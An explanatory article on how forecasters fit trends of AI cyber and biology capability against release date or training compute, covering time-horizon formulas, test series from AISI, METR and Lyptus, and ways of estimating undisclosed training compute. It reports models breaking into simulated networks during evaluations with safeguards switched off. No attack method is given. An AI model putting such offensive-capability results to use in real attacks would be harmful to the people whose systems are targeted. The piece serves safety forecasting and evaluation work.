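# Release date or training compute: choosing the x-axis for dangerous capability trends

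## What a capability trend is and what its horizontal axis does

A capability trend is a line through the test results of successive AI models. Governments, AI companies and independent testers use these lines to track abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and forecasters extend them to estimate when a model will reach a dangerous level. The vertical axis shows the test score. For the horizontal axis, a forecaster can choose each model's release date, the amount of computation used to train it, that amount adjusted for better methods, or its position in some ordering of models. This choice doesn't affect the scores, but it changes the slope and often the predicted date.

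### Scores, thresholds and crossing dates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks cyberattack skills in this way. The tasks in its "narrow cyber suite" require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, for instance by reverse engineering a program or attacking a web application. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* summarizes each model's results as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

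A score series is the results of successive models on the same test, measured in the same way. To keep its measurements consistent, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, and accepts that this understates what recent models can do. It has results under that cap for models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Mythos Preview, though the earlier ones got about ten runs each and the later ones about five. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses only 70 of its 96 tasks so that new models can still be compared with old ones.

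The nonprofit evaluator METR, which introduced the time horizon, enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). Its estimates for existing models changed as a result, mostly because of the new task mix and random noise between runs. Anyone who had combined old and new scores in one trend would have mistaken part of that change for progress.

AISI fits its trend only to frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model on the measure in question when they appeared. Many releases are not at the frontier. For example, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. A trend that included such models would describe the average release, but a forecaster worried about the first dangerous model needs to track the leading ones.

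A threshold is the score that the forecaster treats as dangerous. Companies set thresholds in their safety frameworks, which tie precautions to levels of capability, but they usually describe them in words instead of giving a score. OpenAI places a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had already reached the Critical level.

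That wording doesn't specify a time horizon. To use AISI's series, a forecaster has to choose a horizon to stand for "Critical", such as an 80% horizon of 40 hours, and any precise choice is hard to defend. AISI's narrow tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. Its "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, come closer to a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. That is alarming evidence about the threshold, but a jump from never to always gives a forecaster almost no slope to extend.

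The crossing date is the date on which a fitted trend reaches the threshold. AISI does not give one for its curve, on which the horizon doubles every few months. Its researchers describe the curve as a summary of past results and state that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Any crossing date derived from AISI's data is therefore the forecaster's own estimate, and it depends on the choice of threshold and axis.

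### How testers compute a time horizon

The computation starts with how long people take to complete each task. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.

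The models then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a separate success curve to each model's record. Their formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit chooses h and β for each model so that the curve matches its passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how fast success falls away as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

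80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. With a β of 0.8, the 80% horizon would be about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested.

The 50% and 80% horizons are read from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements, and improving a model's results can lower one while raising the other. METR (2026) changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply.

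METR has published corrections to common misreadings of these numbers. A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time a model spends working, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, so AISI's figure of 16 minutes applies to little beyond tasks like those in AISI's suite.

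Time horizon estimates have wide error bars. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. This uncertainty matters less for a trend than for a single estimate. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all the models' horizons together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single point on it.

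The top end of a series is a worse problem, because tests run out of hard tasks and changing the horizontal axis doesn't fix that. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under the token cap. When a model never fails the long tasks, there are no failures among them to show where the fitted curve should fall. METR marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable in May 2026. Its later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

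### Where the compute goes

A model's score depends on two stages of training and on how the testers then run it. All three use compute.

In pretraining, a developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. For years this stage took nearly all of the training compute. Post-training follows, and its most important part is now reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For example, the model attempts a programming problem, a program checks the result, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024, though they allow that it could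 have been a one-time boost.

Inference is the use of the finished model. Every token uses compute, so a model that reasons at length before answering uses more than one that answers at once. During a test, the tester controls much of this compute use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow tasks and 100 million on its cyber ranges, where a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. With no cap on the narrow tasks, success rates rise so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The same model can therefore have very different scores, even though its release date and training compute are fixed.

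A model can change without getting a new name. After AISI first tested Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed a previously unsolved range in 3 of 10 attempts. A carelessly compiled data set would give both versions the same date.

Researchers count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of the kind that AI chips perform. (FLOP per second, which looks similar in print, is a chip's speed.) Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses

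10,000 × 8,640,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With ten times as many chips over the same period, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶, one order of magnitude (OOM) more. An OOM is a factor of ten, so a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. Kwa and colleagues cite an increase of at least 10,000 times (4 OOMs) in the training compute of leading language models from GPT-2 in 2019 to early 2025.

### The four axes

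Release date is the simplest axis. Kwa and colleagues use the day the developer first publicly announced the model, and nearly every model of interest has such a date.

A training compute axis places each model by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, on a logarithmic scale where each step is a factor of ten. Many developers don't publish this number, and available figures may or may not include post-training.

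Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let developers reach the same performance with less compute.

The last axis can be simply the order in which the models appeared, or it can be a capability index like the one from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number.

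Only a release-date axis gives a crossing date directly. On a compute axis, the fitted line meets the threshold at a quantity of FLOP, perhaps 10²⁸, and the forecaster must also forecast when somebody will train a model with that much compute. With an index as the axis, the forecaster must likewise forecast when a model will reach the index value at the crossing.

The choice of axis matters because it affects the trend's slope, and crossing dates are far more sensitive to slope than to the height of the line. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of their chosen threshold of 167 hours, or one month of human work. At one doubling every 218 days, the trend would reach that threshold in 4.8 years. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years longer if each doubling took twice as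 long.

### Date as a stand-in, compute as one cause

Release date works as an axis because it is a proxy for the causes of progress that have been changing over time, including larger training runs, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning, and more compute at inference. Kwa and colleagues discuss how all of these, along with AI systems taking over some of the research, could change the slope of their trend. Training compute is itself a cause, since a developer who trains the same design for longer on more data will normally get a better model. But it is one cause among several, and a developer with better methods can beat an older model without using more compute.

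Release date and training compute are hard to tell apart in past data. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has doubled every six to ten months, or grown by 0.36 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. As long as that pace holds, each year corresponds to about half an order of magnitude of compute, so a series of scores will look equally tidy on both axes. A good fit on either axis is therefore weak evidence that it is the right one.

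Date trends and compute trends give different forecasts when the causes of capability growth stop moving together. Suppose a threshold lies 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond today's largest training run. If compute grows by half an OOM a year, developers reach the threshold in four years, and a date trend fitted to the same history would give the same answer. If spending slows and compute grows at half that pace, the compute trend puts the crossing eight years away, while the date trend still puts it at four. The compute trend can also be wrong if developers shift their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Scores may then climb while models barely move along an axis that counts only pretraining FLOP, and a forecaster using that axis would expect the crossing too late.

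## Fitting the trend against release date

The main published trends in AI cyber capability are based on scores plotted against release date. The date is public for every released model, even when the developer discloses nothing about training. A trend over time also includes every cause of improvement, without the forecaster having to measure any of them. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by the security company Irregular, models scored near zero on the hardest tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late fall. Irregular attributes the jump to a mix of better reasoning, better-curated training data and changes in the software around the models. Training compute would account for only part of that jump.

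A later release date doesn't itself make a model better. If a developer holds a model back for a year, it is no better at hacking when it comes out. Successive record holders have also improved for different reasons. Some were bigger, some had better data, and OpenAI's o1 reasoned at length before answering. It can seem suspicious that a single trend line against release date fits them all, especially since GPT-2 and GPT-3 came from a much smaller and poorer industry.

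But date is only a proxy for compute, data and methods, which have all improved over time. The trend would be puzzling only if date still had a strong effect after the forecaster had accounted for those causes. The line is also less regular than it looks. Progress sped up around 2024, and the earliest points are so imprecise that very different values would have fitted about as well. The objection does limit how far ahead a forecaster can trust the line, because the line will hold only if the causes, including investment, keep growing at their past combined pace.

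### The procedure

The forecaster first picks the frontier models, and should do so by score rather than reputation. In the 2025 study *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters tested nine models on cyber tasks and fitted the trend to the seven considered state of the art. Those seven included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but not OpenAI's small o4-mini, which came out seven weeks earlier and scored slightly higher. A strict frontier rule would have included o4-mini and left out Gemini.

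Peters suspects that this ranking was noise, because each model had only one attempt at each task. Noisy scores also weaken the strict rule, since some models set records by luck. More attempts per task reduce the problem.

Next, the forecaster gives each model a date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of its time horizon:

log₂(h) = a + b × t

Here h is the horizon, t is the date in months, a sets the height of the line and b is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/b, so a slope of 0.175 doublings per month means one doubling every 5.7 months. A straight line on this scale is an exponential curve on an ordinary one. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on its data from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and the early part of an S-curve provides very little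 information about where the curve will level off.

To get the crossing date, the forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the threshold, then multiplies by the doubling time:

months to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line up or down, but one that grows with capability changes its slope. Time horizons have several errors that grow with capability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the fitting code lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. It also suggests that noise in the estimates of human task times inflates the newest horizons. Correcting for that noise might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

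Cutting a model's horizon by 30% lowers it by about half a doubling. Suppose a trend shows five doublings in 24 months, or one every 4.8 months. If the last model's horizon is half a doubling too high, the true pace from the first model to the last is one doubling every 5.3 months.

### The cyber series

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. AISI gives a starting point only for the second estimate, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from new models and how much from starting the fit later.

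AISI also refitted the February trend with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. But this range understates the real uncertainty, because all the models attempted the same tasks, and an unrepresentative set of tasks would distort every fit.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat the trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were too easy to measure either model well.

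Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the jump. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fits a straight line against release date from early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months before the trend line would have (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months before (1 to 5). The index includes results from AISI's own tests, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

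The other large series comes from Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks. The tasks range from short terminal commands to attacks on real software flaws, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human times. Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those since 2024. The newest frontier models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

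Lyptus's study extends one by Peters, which found a doubling time of about five months since 2019, roughly half of Lyptus's figure for the same period. The early models probably explain much of the difference. Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Extrapolating back at one doubling every five months gives GPT-2, from 2019, a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in the study. Lyptus put GPT-2 at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

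Peters had good reason to be cautious about the early scores. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could only continue a text, so Peters assigned them zero on every capture-the-flag task (a contest problem in which the attacker must find a hidden string). Most of the human times were also estimated with AI help. The line had an R² of 0.94, meaning it accounted for 94% of the variation in the points, but this is weak reassurance because there were only seven models, with more than two years between GPT-3.5 and the next one.

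Peters later announced that the extension would add professional time estimates, several runs per task and tests on real vulnerabilities. These additions address what made the first slope fragile, so Lyptus's figures deserve more weight.

### Where the trend should start

Lyptus's two doubling times come from one data set with two starting dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows the effect of the starting date in more detail for software tasks. It reports doubling times from three starting dates, on both its original task suite and the enlarged one.

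| Models released since | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the enlarged suite, moving the start of the fit from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Switching to the new tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, by about a fifth, because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling times fitted from 2019 match across the two suites partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Old models often can't be retested because developers have withdrawn them.

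Starting the fit late makes sense if the way developers improve models has changed. The arrival of reasoning models is a plausible break, and a slope fitted to data that includes GPT-2 may describe a period that is over. However, a later start leaves fewer models to fit, over a shorter time. Analysts may also be tempted to start the line where the chart looks steep, which will tend to exaggerate the current pace.

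It is safer to start the fit at an event the forecaster can name without looking at the scores, as AISI does with reasoning models, and to report a longer fit next to it. If the two fits give very different crossing dates, the forecast depends on whether the recent pace will last, which the forecaster can't tell from the scores alone.

Doubling times from different sources are also comparable only if they use the same reliability level. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, close to its own cyber figure. METR's doubling time of 89 days (under three months) is shorter, but it is for 50% horizons and starts earlier in 2024.

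### From a doubling time to a crossing date

Suppose a forecaster treats a 50% horizon of 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, as the dangerous level for cyberattacks. GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 3.1 hours in Lyptus's tests. The threshold is about 52 times higher, which is 5.7 doublings. (That this number matches Lyptus's faster doubling time is a coincidence.)

At 9.8 months per doubling, the crossing is 56 months away, in October 2030. At 5.7 months per doubling, it is 32 months away, in October 2028. The choice of start date alone moves the forecast by two years.

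This calculation starts from the latest model's score, which assumes that the model's lead over the trend will last. The usual alternative is to extend the fitted line, which treats the lead as a fluke that will fade. That gives later dates here, because GPT-5.3 Codex was above both of Lyptus's lines. If it was a full doubling above the slow line, for instance, the line would reach 160 hours after about 66 months instead of 56. For cyber, starting from the latest score looks better at the moment, given that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went on to beat AISI's trend.

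The forecast also depends on test conditions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours with ten million tokens per task instead of two million. That increase would bring the faster forecast forward by about ten months. The 160-hour threshold is also far beyond AISI's longest narrow task, so the forecaster has to assume that the doubling continues on much longer tasks.

### Biology

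The biology series below give scores by date, but the scores measure accuracy on questions or short tasks, not time horizons. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* covers 27 models over three years on eight benchmarks. The top score rose more than fourfold on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to help with laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

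A percentage can't keep doubling, so one option is to change the procedure and fit a line to the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. That still leaves the forecaster with few useful data points. TakeOverBench's online tracker *Biological weapons development* lists virology scores of 44% for o3 in April 2025, 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Of these three, only o3 and Opus 4.5 set records, and the slope of a line through two scores four percentage points apart would mostly reflect noise.

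Choosing the threshold is even harder. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes results collected by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, in which frontier models' scores were rising on every biology test and were close to the maximum on many. Models had already outperformed human experts on many of the tests, so if that is the threshold, they have crossed it. If the threshold is instead real help in making a weapon, scores may max out well before models reach it, and no date fitted to those scores would be informative.

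### Which date to use

A model has several dates. Its developer finishes training it, starts using it internally, perhaps offers a preview to selected customers, and then releases it. Later the developer may replace it with a stronger checkpoint under the same name.

The right date depends on the danger. For damage a model might do inside the company, or for theft of the model, the relevant date is when the developer first had it. The end of training is the closest match, but companies seldom publish that date. For attacks by ordinary customers, the relevant date is general release, and for attacks by people with early access, it is the start of the preview.

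Some attackers will want a model they can download and strip of its safeguards, so for them the release of comparable open weights matters most. Lyptus found that the open-weight GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, and AISI later measured a gap of about four months for GLM-5.2. Adding four to six months to the faster forecast above moves the crossing from October 2028 to between February and April 2029.

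The forecaster has to date every model by the same event, whichever event they pick. A mismatch can matter a lot for an old model like GPT-2, because a point at the far end of the line has a lot of influence on the slope. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version until November. Peters used the November date, but a forecaster who dates models by their first announcement would use February. The growth from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex is about 8.5 doublings. Measured between those two models alone, the doubling time is 9.8 months with the February date and 8.8 months with the November one.

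Each score also has to come from the version available on the chosen date. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the version Anthropic gave to selected partners on April 7, 2026. The checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, and the April version was much stronger. People who disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a leap were sometimes talking about different versions. METR's time horizon for the model comes from an early version, so pairing that score with the April date would make progress look slower than it was.

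The day a tester publishes a score is never the right date to use. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and sometimes much longer. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on December 19, 2025, 25 days after the model's release.

### When the gap between internal and public models changes

Forecasters mostly have to use release dates, even when they care about internal models. This does little harm if the delay between a model's internal availability and its release is constant. If the delay is always three months, internal dates and release dates give the same doubling time, and internal models cross the threshold three months before public ones.

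If the delay before release changes, the slope is wrong too. Suppose a company's internal models double their time horizon every 6 months for 24 months, while the company cuts its delay before release from nine months to three. The public releases then show the same four doublings in only 18 months, or one every 4.5 months. A forecaster using the release dates would predict that a threshold 5.7 doublings away will be crossed in 26 months, although the internal pace implies 34. The extra speed comes from the shrinking delay, so it has to stop when the delay reaches zero.

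For dangerous capabilities the delay may well grow instead, because a developer has more reason to hold a model back as it gets closer to the threshold. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners for this kind of reason. In the faster Lyptus forecast, public models cross the threshold after 32 months. If internal models are three months ahead, they cross after 29. But if the delay has grown to nine months by then, public models don't cross until month 38. A chart of public releases would show progress slowing during those months, while the developer already had a model past the threshold.

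## Finding a training compute figure when developers publish none

A forecaster who plots capability against training compute needs a figure in FLOP for every model in the series. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish one for their leading models. OpenAI reported the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in 2023, and Google reported PaLM's but withheld PaLM 2's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that these companies also no longer give parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. An outsider would use those numbers to work out the compute.

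*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose, and lists training compute among the subjects they disclose least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from stricter scoring, since the organizers raised the standard for several indicators that year (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic facts such as model size and architecture.

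### What Epoch AI's database contains

Most compute figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of more than 3,500 models, though many entries have no compute figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, or 63%. The database can't provide a similar share for frontier models, because Epoch defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute at its release, and a model without a figure can't be ranked, however capable it is.

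Epoch AI has published a list, last revised around mid-2025, of 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It gives a training compute figure for 25 of them and rates only nine of those figures as high-precision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made 19 of the 33 models, but none of the nine with high-precision figures. The eight models without a figure, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all come from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

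Epoch also grades its records by their likely error. The last column below converts each error into years of progress, using the growth rate of 0.36 to 0.6 OOMs a year that Kwa and colleagues cite.

| Grade | 90% range | In OOMs | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | ±0.5 | ±0.8 to 1.4 years |
| Likely | within 10 times | ±1 | ±1.7 to 2.8 years |
| Speculative | within about 31 times | ±1.5 | ±2.5 to 4.2 years |

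A compute figure graded Speculative could put a 2026 model at a level of compute typical of 2023. The grade describes the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its grade suggests.

### Parameters times tokens times six

When a developer has published the size of a model and of its training data, an outsider can count the arithmetic directly. To predict one token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

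training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches Epoch's entry. If a developer runs through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the formula should use only the parameters that are active for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion are active per token, using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of 20.

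The formula is less accurate for small models. The original 2017 Transformer had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables for words, which need almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a tiny share of the parameters in a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

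If the tokens are only those of pretraining, the result leaves out post-training. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

### Chips times time times utilization

Sometimes the developer, or a journalist, has revealed the hardware instead. The formula is then

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

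Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. That chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If ImageGPT's chips ran at 50% utilization, its training compute would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. An error in the assumed utilization has a modest effect here, and Epoch would still grade such an estimate Confident. The number format can matter more, because chips run faster when they calculate with fewer digits. ImageGPT's developer didn't state the format, so Epoch had to assume one. For MedBERT, not knowing the format could change the estimate by a factor of four.

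For closed models, the chip count and training time are usually known only from rumors. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports of both. Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, although the list of large models places it one grade higher.

### Working back from cost

Dividing a model's training cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours that money would buy, and from that a rough compute figure. In March 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the cost was $30 million and a chip-hour cost $2, the budget would cover 15 million chip-hours. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

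Each of those inputs is uncertain. A company that owns its chips may pay much less than the rental price, and "cost" may or may not include failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI used the same remark to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly an order of magnitude, and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵.

### Working back from test scores

If even the cost is unknown, Epoch sometimes infers compute from performance. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch hid known figures and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The worst estimate for an individual model was for DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight Chinese model,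 and was 4.6 times too high.

The calculation attributes every gain in score to compute, so it is likely to overestimate the compute of a model with unusually good methods. For this reason, Epoch didn't apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and probably benefited from better algorithms. Epoch also left out reasoning models such as o1, because their scores depend partly on inference compute.

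A compute estimate inferred from a model's benchmark score is of no use for a trend of scores against compute. Suppose documented models score 40% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 60% at 10²⁵, and a closed model scores 80%. Extending the line gives an estimate of 10²⁶ for the closed model, but its developer actually used 3 × 10²⁵ and had better methods. If a forecaster plots the score against the estimate, the new point will fall exactly on the line. This looks like confirmation that compute predicts scores, but the point is there only because the line was used to estimate the compute. Epoch AI warns users to exclude such figures from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

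The filter may miss estimates that depend on benchmark scores indirectly. Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a guess that starts from the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose entry Epoch had imputed from benchmark scores. Measuring the trend on a different test, such as a cyber suite, helps only a little, because models that do well on that test tend to do well on the benchmark from which Epoch inferred the compute.

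### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that disclosing this has a competitive downside, but considered the matter too important to keep private.

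The statement covers models released in 2026, so it doesn't settle anything about earlier ones. McCandlish specified that some of the models included in "most" had advanced the frontier of capability, which suggests the word didn't mean mainly the small, cheap ones. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by McCandlish. The figure is an upper limit, and it doesn't give the compute used for any single model.

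McCandlish doesn't name the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of training runs, guesses in a reply to that post that they include the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5. If that is right, the statement is least informative to forecasters about Anthropic's strongest models.

Nesov's outside estimate for the Opus 4 generation had been about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the new limit, based partly on Anthropic's prices and the cost of running a model of a given size. After the statement, Nesov roughly halved the estimate of the hardware involved. Some of the gap may come from the number format, because Nesov's earlier figure assumed low-precision operations. These typically run twice as fast on the same chip, so one training budget can correspond to two different FLOP counts. Epoch's range for the 2025 model Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,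 is compatible with the statement.

Extrapolating from older models would have done much worse. In Epoch's 2025 projections, the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, at least 20 times what most of that year's Claude models used. The trend describes the largest runs, and the most capable models can use far less compute. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over four times Anthropic's limit for models that surpassed it in capability a year later.

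On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, following a similar release by OpenAI in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. It can't replace a compute figure, because a developer can lower the loss with more compute or with better methods, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

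### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model may pose systemic risks, and the developer must notify the European Commission. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form with an entry for training compute, which is meant for the authorities. The Act does not require developers to publish the figure, and officials must protect trade secrets.

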